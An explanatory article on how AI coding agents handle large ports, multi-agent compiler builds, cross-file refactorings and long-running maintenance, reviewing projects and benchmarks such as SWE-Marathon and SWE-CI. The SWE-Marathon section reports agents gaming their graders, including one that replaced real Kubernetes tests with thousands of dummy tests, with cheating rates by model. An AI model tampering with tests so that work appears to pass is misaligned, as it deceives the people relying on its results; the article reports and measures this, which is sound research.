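A second Microsoft team replaced the Python runtime of its product, Copilot Cowork, with a Rust one while customers were using it. Copilot Cowork carries out multi-step office tasks for users. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026), an article under the byline of the Microsoft engineer Bas Brekelmans, describes how a small team started with an empty repository in January and released the product worldwide about four and a half months later, before the move to Rust.

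Similar functions in Python and Rust can give different results. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, whereas Rust's ordinary rounding function gives 3. In a live service, both versions must also be able to read each other's saved work. A task that began under the Python version may finish under the Rust version, so Rust has to read whatever Python saved. If the team switches over a few machines at a time, a user's next request may land on a machine that still runs Python, which then has to read what Rust saved. Any field that one version writes and the other ignores can be lost, and tests of either version alone will not show it.

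Agents wrote most of Cowork's code. Engineers wrote the specifications and set the architecture and security boundaries. Agents could propose changes but "could not decide what was allowed to happen". Automated checks and agent reviewers examined every change, and engineers reviewed the riskier changes, the effects on the live service, and the cases where automated checks or reviewers disagreed.

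On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the product's backend. That is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day, so people can't have read most of them carefully. The team must have trusted its checks a great deal, but the merge count alone isn't evidence that the checks deserved it. The team lists testing those checks among its six main practices. A common way to do this is to plant a bug and see whether any check fails. If the Japanese text bug were planted in `shorten`, a suite of English examples would still pass, which would show that the suite was too weak.

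### One engineer and $120,000

GitHub advertised its port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović, who had used a similar title for his own video about the port, calls that headline true only in a narrow sense. Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the SDK bindings, the code through which programs in other languages use the runtime. Toub described the port more carefully than GitHub's advertisement did. In the passage that Downie quotes, he says a single developer "primarily" completed it while the rest of the team went on adding features.

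The $120,000 covers tokens but not salaries, and most of the missing cost is probably the time people spent overseeing the work. Reading 800,000 lines at 400 an hour would take 2,000 hours, or fifty working weeks, and Jovanović points out that no human read them all. The saving therefore depends on people not reading most of the code, which is reasonable only to the extent that something else would have revealed the mistakes. The existing tests could do that for ordinary behaviour, but for the differences in the table above, a team would need either a comparison with the old version or a reviewer who knew where the two languages differ.

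In GitHub's own benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the original when an application ran it as a separate process and exchanged messages with it, and 6 to 21 times as fast when the application loaded it directly, or in-process. In-process loading was still off by default in October, so only those who turned it on got the larger gains. Users of a coding agent also spend much of their time waiting for the model. If a step takes ten seconds and the runtime accounts for half a second, making the runtime five times as fast saves 0.4 seconds. The gain matters more to a company that runs thousands of sessions on the same servers.

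### Older systems

Both Copilot products were young, so most of the people who had designed them were still there to ask. GitHub first released its command-line agent to the public in September 2025, and Cowork's repository was less than a year old. Arie van Deursen, a software engineering researcher at Delft University of Technology, worries about older programs whose designers are no longer available. He wrote *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* in response to a job advertisement that Microsoft's Galen Hunt posted in December 2025. Hunt's goal was to remove all C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030, and his guiding target was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Four days later, he added that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows with AI.

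Van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that AI would let a few engineers modernise a system of several million lines in months. His worry was that board members in government and finance would put off work on their old systems while they waited for it. He recommends that they start on five things now:

- Break the dependencies between parts of the system, so that a team can replace one at a time.
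- Learn what the system is supposed to do, so that someone can interpret any difference between old and new.
- Make the code more uniform, because variety makes translation harder.
- Build up the tests, using the old system's own output to generate them.
- Make it possible to run old and new versions of a component side by side and compare the results.

None of these steps translates any code, and all of them cost money.

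Van Deursen's argument about speed is now partly out of date. Copilot's port produced about 240,000 lines a month, a quarter of Hunt's target, and Bun's agents worked at well over the target rate. But neither case contradicts the rest of his argument, because both programs already had much of what he asks for. Bun had a test suite in a language the port didn't touch, and the Copilot runtime could be divided into pieces small enough for 128 pull requests. If a tax system had no tests, its designers had retired long ago and its parts all read the same database, the invented pull request would fail at step 1, because there would be no component to pick. Agents may well reduce the work of van Deursen's preparations, as he allows, but a successful port of a young TypeScript program is little evidence of how much.

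### Gradual and all at once

The Copilot port took about nine times as long as Bun's eleven days and produced about the same amount of Rust. The difference nearly disappears when measured to the public release, because Bun's stable version came out about fifteen and a half weeks after the port began. This comparison is rough, since Bun's team did plenty of other work in that time. Still, an all-at-once port introduces all its bugs at once, and somebody has to find them before or after the release.

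In a gradual port, components move a few at a time, so if a release breaks something, the likely causes are the components that moved since the last release. Bun's port arrived as a single pull request of about 2,188 files, according to Techzine, and a bug found the next day could have been in any of them. A gradual port can also stop halfway and leave a working program, though it would be written in two languages.

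Replacing components one at a time requires the temporary joining code that Sumner wanted to avoid. While that code is there, every developer has to work in two languages. Each call between the languages also takes time to convert the data, which limits the speed gains and can even make a half-finished port slower than the original. Each Rust component has to fit the TypeScript around it, so the new program tends to inherit the old one's design unless the team reworks it later.

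How hard it is to join old and new code depends on the languages. JavaScript code can pass Rust a copy of a string and leave the original to the garbage collector, so the two sides don't have to coordinate when memory is freed. Joining Bun's Zig code to Rust would have required an explicit rule at every temporary boundary about which side frees what, and Sumner's team kept getting such rules wrong.

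## Writing a new program with many agents at once

In both ports, the old version showed the agents what the program should do and how to organise it. Agents that write a new program have to settle the organisation themselves and then keep to it. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published on 5 February 2026, describes a large attempt at this. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen agents spend two weeks writing a C compiler in Rust. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then new.

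He asked for a compiler that used no one else's code and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He specified some aspects of its design, such as an intermediate form between C and machine code that could be optimised in several rounds, and left the details to the agents. They had no internet access, so they could not look up an existing compiler, but the model had very probably seen several in its training data.

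### Claiming and merging tasks

A simple loop kept the agents going. Whenever a session ended, the harness started another, and each session went roughly like this:

1. The agent starts with an empty context window and reads the project's notes and test results.
2. It picks a task, usually the next most obvious one, and claims it by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder that all the agents share through Git. If two agents claim the same task, Git refuses the second claim, and that agent has to choose something else.
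3. It does the work in its own copy of the repository.
4. It fetches the other agents' changes, sorts out any conflicts with its own, uploads the result and deletes its claim.

Carlini's agents worked in separate copies of the code, so they didn't undo each other's work as Bun's agents did in a shared folder. Their changes still often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

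No agent was in charge, and the agents could not message each other. A new session could learn from earlier ones only through the code, its history and the notes, which Carlini told the agents to update often. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

He also gave some agents ongoing jobs. One looked for duplicate code and combined it, because models often write a function that the program already has. Another reviewed the code's structure as an experienced Rust developer might, and others worked on documentation, the compiler's speed, and the speed of the programs it produced.

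### Finding out what was broken

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and how they reported results, since agents with nobody to ask will work towards whatever the tests measure. He kept the printed output to a few lines so that it would not fill the context window, and sent the details to log files that an agent could search. Agents would also spend hours rerunning tests, so he added a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered the whole suite.

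At first, the work was easy to divide because hundreds of tests were failing for separate reasons, and each agent could take a different test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

Working in parallel stopped helping when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because it was one enormous job that either worked or didn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

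Carlini solved this by using GCC, the long-established free C compiler. A kernel consists of thousands of files that are compiled separately, so two compilers can each handle some of them. His harness compiled a random selection of the files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, no bugs had shown up in the selection. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again, to narrow down where the fault was. Halving the number of possible files each time would narrow 1,000 files to one in about ten rounds. Each agent had a different selection, so each found different bugs.

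GCC therefore provided an outside check on whether the compiled code behaved correctly, and it turned one big failure into many small ones that the agents could share out. It did not help with organising the new compiler. Most new programs don't have even this much help. A company that wants a booking system of its own design, for example, cannot swap in parts of one that already works.

### Right separately, wrong together

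Each file compiled by the new compiler eventually worked alongside files compiled by GCC, but some pairs of files still failed when the new compiler compiled both. Carlini doesn't explain the cause, but an invented example shows how two agents could produce this kind of bug.

Programs pass values between functions in registers, small slots inside the processor. Suppose that a register has room for 32 bits and the value needs only 8. The other 24 may hold leftovers from earlier work, so either the function making the call or the function receiving it has to clear them. The new compiler starts out cautious and generates code that clears them at both ends, as GCC does. Then two agents set out to make its output faster:

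- Agent A sees that every receiving function clears the leftovers, so it removes the clearing from the calls. All the tests pass.
- Agent B, working at the same time in its own copy, sees that every call clears the leftovers, so it removes the clearing from the receiving functions. All the tests pass.

The two edits are in different files, so Git merges them without a conflict. After the merge, nothing clears the old bits left in a register. If a program passes the number 200 in a register that last held 4,096, the receiving function may read 4,296.

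Each agent was right about the code it was working on. The claim files would not have prevented the bug, because the two tasks had different names, and Rust's compiler would have accepted the merged code. The bug would also look just like Carlini's pairs. A file compiled by the faulty compiler works with files compiled by GCC, which clear the leftovers themselves, but can fail with another file from the faulty compiler.

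Running the tests again after the merge might catch this if some test happens to pass a small number in a register with leftovers. A written rule that the caller always clears the leftovers would have prevented it, because Agent A would have known to leave the calls alone. But any session that overlooked the rule could break it, and Carlini's project took nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which began with no memory of the others. Dividing the work lets many agents make progress, but no agent sees all the changes, so the pieces fit together only if every agent follows the same decisions about how they connect.

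### What the agents built, and where they got stuck

The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines. It could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as SQLite, the video program FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously difficult one from GCC's developers. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of finished code. That is in the same range as Bun's port and Copilot's, but it leaves out Carlini's time.

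The compiler could not replace GCC. It failed on some projects, and its most optimised output ran less efficiently than GCC's output with optimisation turned off. It also needed GCC for a small piece of 16-bit code used to start Linux on x86 machines, because the version made without GCC was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The project's own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

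He also found that, near the end, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. He set up automatic tests for new commits and enforced them more strictly, which helped, but he still could not fix several of the compiler's faults because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. This is one project without a comparison, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from the program's size and how much from having sixteen agents work on it.

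Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner took the project as a sign that AI automates the writing of code, which makes design and stewardship more important. Carlini himself judged the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

Each new model has raised the limit. According to Carlini, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.7, a later model than the one he used, has done well on a smaller job of the same type in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program so that its output is identical. It rebuilt a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines and more than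 40 commands in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. It warns that models may have seen the original code in training, but agents also rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did.

### A library from one document

Controlled experiments measure how often agents succeed at this without someone like Carlini adjusting the tests as they go. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 open-source Python libraries, for which people wrote requirements documents averaging about 18,800 tokens. An agent gets one document and an empty folder and has to produce the complete library. The benchmark then runs the original project's tests, which the agent hasn't seen, and the score is the average share that pass.

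The documents specify much of the design. They list every file in the original library except the tests, and describe its functions and classes, with their names and arguments. This detail is necessary because the hidden tests call those functions by name. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can follow a design across many files, and is only weak evidence of whether it could come up with a good one.

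When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best score was 40.2%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model got more than five libraries completely right. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 51.8% on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those of 4,000 or more. The commonest failures were of several sorts:

- Python could not find a module, often because the agent had put the package together wrongly. The code inside might be fine.
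- A function's arguments or a class's attributes differed from what the tests expected.
- The agent stopped too soon. GPT-5 never declared itself finished in 84.5% of tasks, often because it had paused to ask a user for confirmation, and there was no user.

The last problem concerns models that are now more than a year old. The other two are failures of global consistency because they come from parts that do not match.

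Ding and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 with the normally hidden tests visible. Its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Having an outside check to use while working therefore helped the agent a great deal, but on average about 40% of the tests still failed even though it could read all of them.

Scores have since gone up a lot. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when *E2E-SWE* (2026) counted only libraries that passed every test, Opus 5 got 23 of the 104 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 8. The two papers' setups may differ, but both results can be true, because an agent can get most of each library right and still leave something broken in most of them.

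*E2E-SWE* also questions the benchmark, attributing its low, similar scores to something other than difficulty. The libraries are fairly small, and models write less code for them than for the larger tasks in the paper's own benchmark, yet nearly all the models the paper tested solved between 8 and 15 of them. One possible cause is that some documents leave out details that the hidden tests require, so even a perfect programmer would fail.

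Training on similar tasks also explains some of the rise, at least in small models. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that training an open model with 35 billion parameters on thousands of library-building tasks raised its NL2Repo-Bench score from 23.8% to 46.4%. The model gained only 1.3 to 6.8 points on four other coding benchmarks, so much of what it learned was specific to this kind of task.

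The researchers also had agents rewrite the training tasks to make them larger and more interconnected. They measured interconnection as the share of all ordered pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through a series of calls, counting each function as reaching itself. If four functions form a single chain of calls, 10 of the 16 pairs qualify. If they form two separate chains of two, 6 qualify, and two agents could each work on one chain without interfering with each other. The rewriting added 5.1 points to the trained model's score, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from interconnection and how much from size.

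### Twenty large projects

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set much bigger jobs in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of twenty tasks. They estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and they give agents 2 to 10 hours. Some tasks are ports, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in Rust, and others are new versions of products such as Slack and Excel. Five involve machine learning. For most tasks, the agent has some tests to work with, and a stricter hidden set decides the result. On some of the product tasks, another agent also tries to use the program in a browser. One Slack clone passed all its server tests, but its users could not get past the registration window.

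An attempt succeeds only if it passes every required check. In June 2026, none of the 13 combinations of harness and model got above 30%, over 1,300 attempts. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports on his blog that Kimi K3 scored 0.420 on the leaderboard in a July update. If that is the same measure, the best agent now fails somewhat more than half the time. The data company Mercor (2026) reports 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an extension of the benchmark, but that is a mean pass rate on twelve different tasks, so it isn't comparable with the other scores.

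One of the twenty tasks repeats Carlini's project on a smaller scale. The agent must write a C compiler in Rust whose compiled programs behave like GCC's on about 900 test programs. In one attempt, an agent running Opus 4.7 submitted as final a compiler that passed 778 of the 780 visible tests, and it scored zero because the grading is all-or-nothing. Carlini's compiler, with its 99% pass rate, would also fail. This grading is harsh on a nearly finished compiler, but it suits the question of whether anyone could use the result without checking it.

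Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 526 failures from ten of the tasks by cause. In 42%, the agent submitted code that did not work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Another 15% were attempts to cheat. The agent stopped early in 8% and relied mainly on its own inadequate checks in 4%. That 4% probably understates the problem of inadequate testing, because GPT-5.5 found some weakness in the agent's own testing in all but two failures. On a task to extend a program that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers, one agent counted 34,212 passes and no failures. The official tests also included invalid programs that should be rejected, but the agent's version of the tests had silently let them through.

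An outside check is useful only if the agent can't cheat by tampering with it. The Kubernetes task required at least 3,000 tests to pass. After about 25 steps, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the task was infeasible and wrote a script to empty the real test files and insert 3,005 dummy tests. The grader caught this attempt and the other 131 that submitted similar tricks. Together they made up about 10% of all attempts. Rates varied by model, from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Opus 4.7 and zero for MiniMax M2.7, which made half as many attempts as the other two. The audit could find only tricks that left a trace, so the true rates may be higher.

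The benchmark results also hint that keeping a design consistent over a long job is hard. When one harness, Terminus 2, had to summarise the conversation to make room, all 71 attempts failed, while 8.9% of its other attempts succeeded. At that rate, about six of the 71 should have passed. The summaries may have dropped decisions that the agent later needed, but harder tasks also tend to produce longer conversations, and the data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

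## One large change across many files

Most professional programming starts from an existing program, and some requests are hard only because they touch so many parts of it. A model can be good at each kind of edit such a request needs and still fail by missing one file.

### Following a change through the code

One way to find every affected place is to build a dependency graph, a map of the codebase that records which functions, classes and fields use which others. Programmers use such graphs for change-impact analysis, which means working out what an edit may affect. Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023), in *CodePlan*, joined this older technique to GPT-4. An ordinary program chose the places to edit, and GPT-4 edited them one at a time:

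1. CodePlan reads the source code and builds the graph.
2. GPT-4 makes the requested change, or a developer supplies it.
3. CodePlan compares the old code with the new, decides what kind of change it was, and marks the places that such a change may affect.
4. GPT-4 gets one marked place at a time, along with the earlier edits that led there. It edits the code or replies that no change is needed.
5. CodePlan updates the graph and repeats step 3 for the new edit.
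6. When no marked places are left, a compiler or type checker (a tool that looks for mismatched types without running the program) examines the whole codebase. Any errors start another pass.

The rules in step 3 depend on the kind of change. If a function's arguments change, CodePlan marks everything that calls it. If only the function's body changes, CodePlan marks the callers only when the edit has an effect visible outside the function.

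Suppose the video company from the milliseconds example notifies customers when a conversion finishes, and now wants its emails to be in each customer's language. `notifier.py` defines a general class, `Notifier`, with a function `send(text)`. `mail.py` and `sms.py` define special kinds of notifier for emails and text messages, each with its own `send` that overrides (replaces) the general one. In `jobs.py`, a function called `finish_job` calls `send` on whichever kind of notifier the customer chose. `worker.py` calls `finish_job` at the end of each conversion. The developer asks for a new argument in the email version, and CodePlan's rules would lead through the files like this:

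| File | Edit | What the rules mark next |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.py` | `send(text)` becomes `send(text, language)` | The general `send` in `notifier.py`, which this one overrides |
| `notifier.py` | The general `send` gets the same argument | The version in `sms.py`, the call in `jobs.py`, and `mail.py` again |
| `sms.py` | This `send` gets the argument too | `notifier.py` again |
| `jobs.py` | `finish_job` doesn't know the language, so it gets a `language` argument and passes it on | The call in `worker.py` |
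| `worker.py` | The code looks up the customer's language and passes it to `finish_job` | Nothing |

The repeat visits to `mail.py` and `notifier.py` end with the reply that no change is needed. The process stops at `worker.py` because the edit there doesn't affect its callers. The request was about emails, but completing it required editing a file that never mentions them.

### Searching by name

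An agent like Codex CLI would probably search the text of the codebase for `send(` instead. That search finds four of the five files, along with every unrelated line that sends data over a network. It doesn't find `worker.py`. The agent gets there only if it notices that it has changed `finish_job` as well and searches again, or if a test fails. But a text search also covers files that a dependency graph leaves out:

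| Link to the changed code | Dependency graph | Search for `send` |
|---|---|---|
| `worker.py` calls `finish_job`, which changed because `send` did | Found | Missed, unless the agent also searches for `finish_job` |
| A settings file lists `mail.send` as a job to run every night | Missed, because the file isn't code | Found |
| A line stores the function under another name, `notify`, and other files call `notify(text)` | Found if the tool can trace the new name | The line is found, but not the calls |
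| The program reads the name of the function to call from a database | Missed | Missed |

Bairi and colleagues acknowledge that CodePlan could not track links that run through configuration files or assumptions such as a list being in sorted order. They also warn that graphs are harder to build for languages like Python, which don't require type declarations. An agent could use both methods, since they miss different things.

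### Letting the compiler find the places

A simpler method is to make the first edit, run the compiler, and fix whatever errors appear until none remain. Bairi and colleagues compared CodePlan with this method on six codebases. In the largest, where developers had replaced an old logging library, the finished change touched 97 files and 438 blocks of code. CodePlan edited all 438 blocks, while the compiler-led method missed 101. CodePlan got five of the six codebases to pass the automatic check and match the developers' edits, while the compiler-led method got none.

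In two of the Python codebases, the type checker reported no errors after the first edit, so the simpler method had none to work from. In one, the edit added an argument with a default value, so the old calls were still valid, though the developers had updated them. In the other, a function began expecting an extra entry in the data its callers passed to it. CodePlan marked the callers, and GPT-4 edited all ten places.

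Compiler errors can also point to the wrong place. If one file has the new version of `send` and another still has the old one, a C# compiler reports the new version as the mistake. A model that repairs the reported line will undo the change the developer asked for.

The experiment covered only six codebases, and the researchers took the starting edits from changes that developers had already finished. They measured success by agreement with the developers' version, not by whether the program still behaved correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence about finding places to edit, but weaker evidence about whether the finished program works.

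### 170 refactorings in seven languages

In newer benchmarks, the agent must find the code that needs changing. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Bench ProMax* from refactoring commits in open-source projects. They began with 29,782 commits made since January 2025 that changed both code and tests and had "refactor" in the message. They kept only commits where the project could run in a container and the developers' version passed the tests. People, with help from language models, then discarded changes that were too simple or confined to one file, removed unfair tests and rewrote every task description. This left 170 tasks from 70 projects in Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Rust. The developers' solutions change an average of 11.5 files and 262 lines, not counting tests.

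One task comes from F Prime, NASA's framework for flight software. Nearly every file loaded one central settings file, so changing a single value there meant recompiling almost everything. The fix split up the settings file and pointed the rest of the program to a new one. It changed 244 files, including tests, and added 591 lines, an average of about 2.4 per file.

Some of the tasks involve more than refactoring. The researchers used a model to label them, and it labeled 43.5% as including a new feature and 41.2% as including a bug fix. One task is to make the diagram program PlantUML schedule by the hour, when it could previously handle only whole days.

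An agent solves a task only if every test passes. The researchers ran six models in two harnesses, with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per task. One harness, mini-swe-agent, is deliberately minimal. The other, OpenHands, has more elaborate tools for editing files and running commands. The percentages solved were:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% |
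| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% |

GPT-5.2 scored nearly twice as high in OpenHands as in the minimal harness. It averaged 115 steps per task in OpenHands but only 25 in the minimal harness, far fewer than any other model, so it may have stopped there before reaching every file. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5 took about the same number of steps in both harnesses and also did much better in OpenHands.

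An agent that scores 41.2% may still have handled most individual files correctly. If it handled each file correctly 93% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would finish about 42% of twelve-file tasks. Real mistakes are not independent, and the tasks range up to 182 files, but the calculation shows how sharply all-or-nothing grading lowers scores on changes that span many files.

Compilers did not obviously help. GPT-5.2, running in OpenHands, solved 48% of the Python tasks and 19% of the Java tasks, even though Java's compiler checks types throughout the program and Python's tools usually don't. This is weak evidence about whether compilers help, because the Java tasks touch about twice as many files and there are fewer than thirty tasks in each language.

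Shi and colleagues conclude that the main failure is incomplete refactoring, in which the agent changes the central files but leaves out others that depend on them. They found that agents often edited the core of a change correctly but missed distant calls, settings, documentation and test data. They also compared how many files Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 changed with how many the developers had changed. The numbers matched for changes of up to about five files, but the agents changed fewer files than the developers in larger ones. Of the agents' patches, 90% touched about ten files or fewer, compared with about twenty or fewer for the same share of the developers' patches.

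The file counts are indirect evidence for this. They compare all the patches together, so they don't show that a missing file caused any particular failure. An agent can change fewer files by skipping the documentation, which causes no test failures, and some agents may have found a valid solution that needed fewer edits. Failed attempts also took more rounds than successful ones, as agents edited files, ran into failing tests and undid their work. The agents may have lost track of the plan, but harder tasks would take more rounds anyway.

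### From one release to the next

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) builds broader tasks from the release notes of seven Python projects. The agent gets the code of one release, the notes for the next, and the text of any issues and pull requests those notes link to, and has to make all the changes. Across the 48 tasks, the developers edited an average of 21 files and 611 lines per task, and an average of 874 tests grade each result. About 81 of these tests fail on the old code and must pass afterwards, and nearly all the rest check for regressions.

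GPT-5 solved 21% of the tasks in SWE-EVO, compared with 65% in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 23%, compared with 73%. The drop is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified, where models had memorised some of the repairs. The projects in SWE-EVO are also public, so memorisation could have raised scores there too.

Le and colleagues give 25% as the best result, for GPT-5.4. But their full results include a higher score, 39.6%, for GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in a harness called SWE-agent. The same model solved 4.2% of the tasks in another harness, OpenHands. GLM-5 also fell, from 37.5% in SWE-agent to 8.3% in OpenHands, although OpenHands had helped it on Shi and colleagues' tasks. Le and colleagues attribute these drops to sensitivity to the harness. With only 48 tasks, a score of 25% is consistent with a true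 rate from 15% to 39%, so the ranking of the models means little.

The tasks seem to be hard because they are broad. In an analysis that evidently covers only some of the models, about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness. Those tasks combined nearly 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest group averaged fewer than two. Agents often completed part of a task. Le and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score, the share of the initially failing tests that the agent fixed, which drops to zero if the agent breaks anything that used to work. GPT-5.4 scored 34% on it.

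Neither benchmark has results for models from the second half of 2026. Those models might do better, as newer models have at writing Python libraries from documents. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, reports that the top models score well under 50% on its refactoring tasks. These tasks come from ten large projects in six languages and need about 1.7 times as many file edits as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. Together, all these results suggest that agents in 2026 could often complete a change across ten or twenty files, but not reliably enough for people to merge the change without checking it.

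### Different mistakes with the same score

None of these scores shows why an agent failed. Suppose three agents add language support to the video company's notifications, and the hidden tests call `send("Your video is ready", "de")` on every kind of notifier. The first agent never opens `sms.py`. The second does, but puts the two arguments in the wrong order. The third stores the language inside each notifier when the program creates it, so `send` needs no new argument. All three fail the tests, but the third agent's program may work correctly, and if the request didn't specify the new argument, its design is as valid as the developers'.

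Shi and colleagues tried to rule out the third kind of failure by rewriting the task descriptions until they fully specified the change. Release notes are much less specific. One of Le and colleagues' tasks is to update DVC, a tool for managing data files. According to one of its release notes, the command `dvc remote add` will no longer silently overwrite existing sections of the settings, but the note doesn't specify whether the command should stop with an error, ask the user, or require an extra option. The linked discussion may settle this, and GPT-5 solved two fewer tasks without such links.

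Le and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read the failed attempts and pick the main cause of each one. It attributed over 60% of GPT-5's failures to misreading or departing from the instructions. Nobody has checked these labels against human judgments, and GPT-5 mini could easily have labeled an attempt a misreading when it followed a reasonable interpretation of a vague note but failed the tests.

CodePlan's evaluation separated two of the causes by counting the blocks an agent should have edited and then comparing the edits themselves. On one codebase, GPT-4 edited all 151 blocks that needed changes on the first pass but left four compiler errors, which it fixed on the second. When the researchers stopped telling GPT-4 about earlier edits and related code, it left 39 of the 151 blocks unedited on the first pass. In some cases CodePlan had sent GPT-4 to the right function, but GPT-4 did not identify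 any change to make there. More passes made the result worse. By the third, GPT-4 had edited 54 blocks that needed no change, and the number of compiler errors had doubled.

*Coherence Collapse* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, relies on a similar distinction in its method for tracing where an agent goes wrong after it has reached the relevant code. The difference matters to reviewers because a careful reader may spot a wrong edit in the diff, but a missed file does not appear there. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know the program well or repeat the agent's search.

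## Maintaining a project through months of its history

The benchmarks in the last section discard an agent's code after grading it, so a missed file affects the result of only one task. In a working project, the mistake stays in the program and the next change builds on it. Two benchmarks from March 2026 reproduce this by making each change the starting point for the next. In SWE-CI, an agent starts from an earlier version of a program and works step by step towards the version its developers reached months later. In SWE-Milestone, first published as EvoClaw, the agent builds a series of features taken from a project's history.

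### Requirements that depend on the agent's last attempt

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task has a base version and a target version of a project, separated on average by 233 days and 71 commits. The agent starts from the base and tries to make it pass the target's tests, but it doesn't have to reproduce the developers' individual commits.

Chen and colleagues describe the process with two functions:

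- `require(current code, target code)` finds the tests that the target passes and the current code doesn't, and turns that gap into a list of requirements.
- `code(requirements, current code)` carries out the requirements and returns the next version of the code.

SWE-bench in effect uses each function once. SWE-CI applies `require` to the agent's latest code after every round, so if the agent breaks something, its next assignment can include the repair.

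Two agents, normally running on the same model, split the work. The "architect" reads the failing tests and the source code, then writes down the one to five most urgent requirements. It describes how the program should behave and leaves the implementation to the "programmer", which edits the code. Both can read the tests, but neither may run them. The benchmark runs them between rounds, for up to 20 rounds.

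Suppose the video company's program is one of the tasks, with only eight tests. This is how two rounds might go:

| Test | Base | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts a file | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reports how long a job took | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Retries a failed job | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reads an old settings file | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cancels a job | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
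| Runs urgent jobs first | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pauses a job | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Runs two jobs at once | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Tests passed** | **5** | **6** | **7** |

In round 1, the architect sees three failing tests and asks the programmer to add urgent jobs and pausing first. To support pausing, the programmer replaces the field that recorded whether a job was running with one that can also hold "paused". The function that cancels jobs still reads the old field, so cancelling stops working.

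In round 2, the architect compares the new code with the target and finds two failing tests. It asks the programmer to make cancelling work again and to let the code run two jobs at once. The programmer gets only cancelling to work. A benchmark with isolated tasks would have stopped after round 1, and its task description would never have mentioned cancelling, because cancelling worked at the start.

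### Scoring every round

After each round, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between base and target the agent has closed:

`(tests passed now − tests the base passes) / (tests the target passes − tests the base passes)`

In the example, the score is (6 − 5) / (8 − 5), or 1/3, after round 1 and 2/3 after round 2. If the code passes fewer tests than the base did, the formula divides the loss by the number the base passed. A version that passed only four tests would score −1/5, and one that passed none would score −1.

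The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the scores from all the rounds. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number the researchers choose. With γ = 1, the example scores 0.50. With γ = 2, it scores 0.56, because the better round came second. An agent that reached 2/3 first and then fell back to 1/3 would also score 0.50 with γ = 1, but 0.44 with γ = 2. Chen and colleagues weight later rounds more heavily because they expect an agent that keeps its code easy to change to do better in those rounds.

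They also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agent never broke a test that had been passing. The example would not count towards this rate, even though the programmer repaired cancelling in the next round.

### Twenty models on SWE-CI

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus models led throughout, and GLM-5 also did well. Within each company, newer models always scored higher than older ones, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026. But most models passed all the target's tests in fewer than half of the tasks. They made most of their progress in the first four rounds, and weaker models often used up all 20 rounds without finishing.

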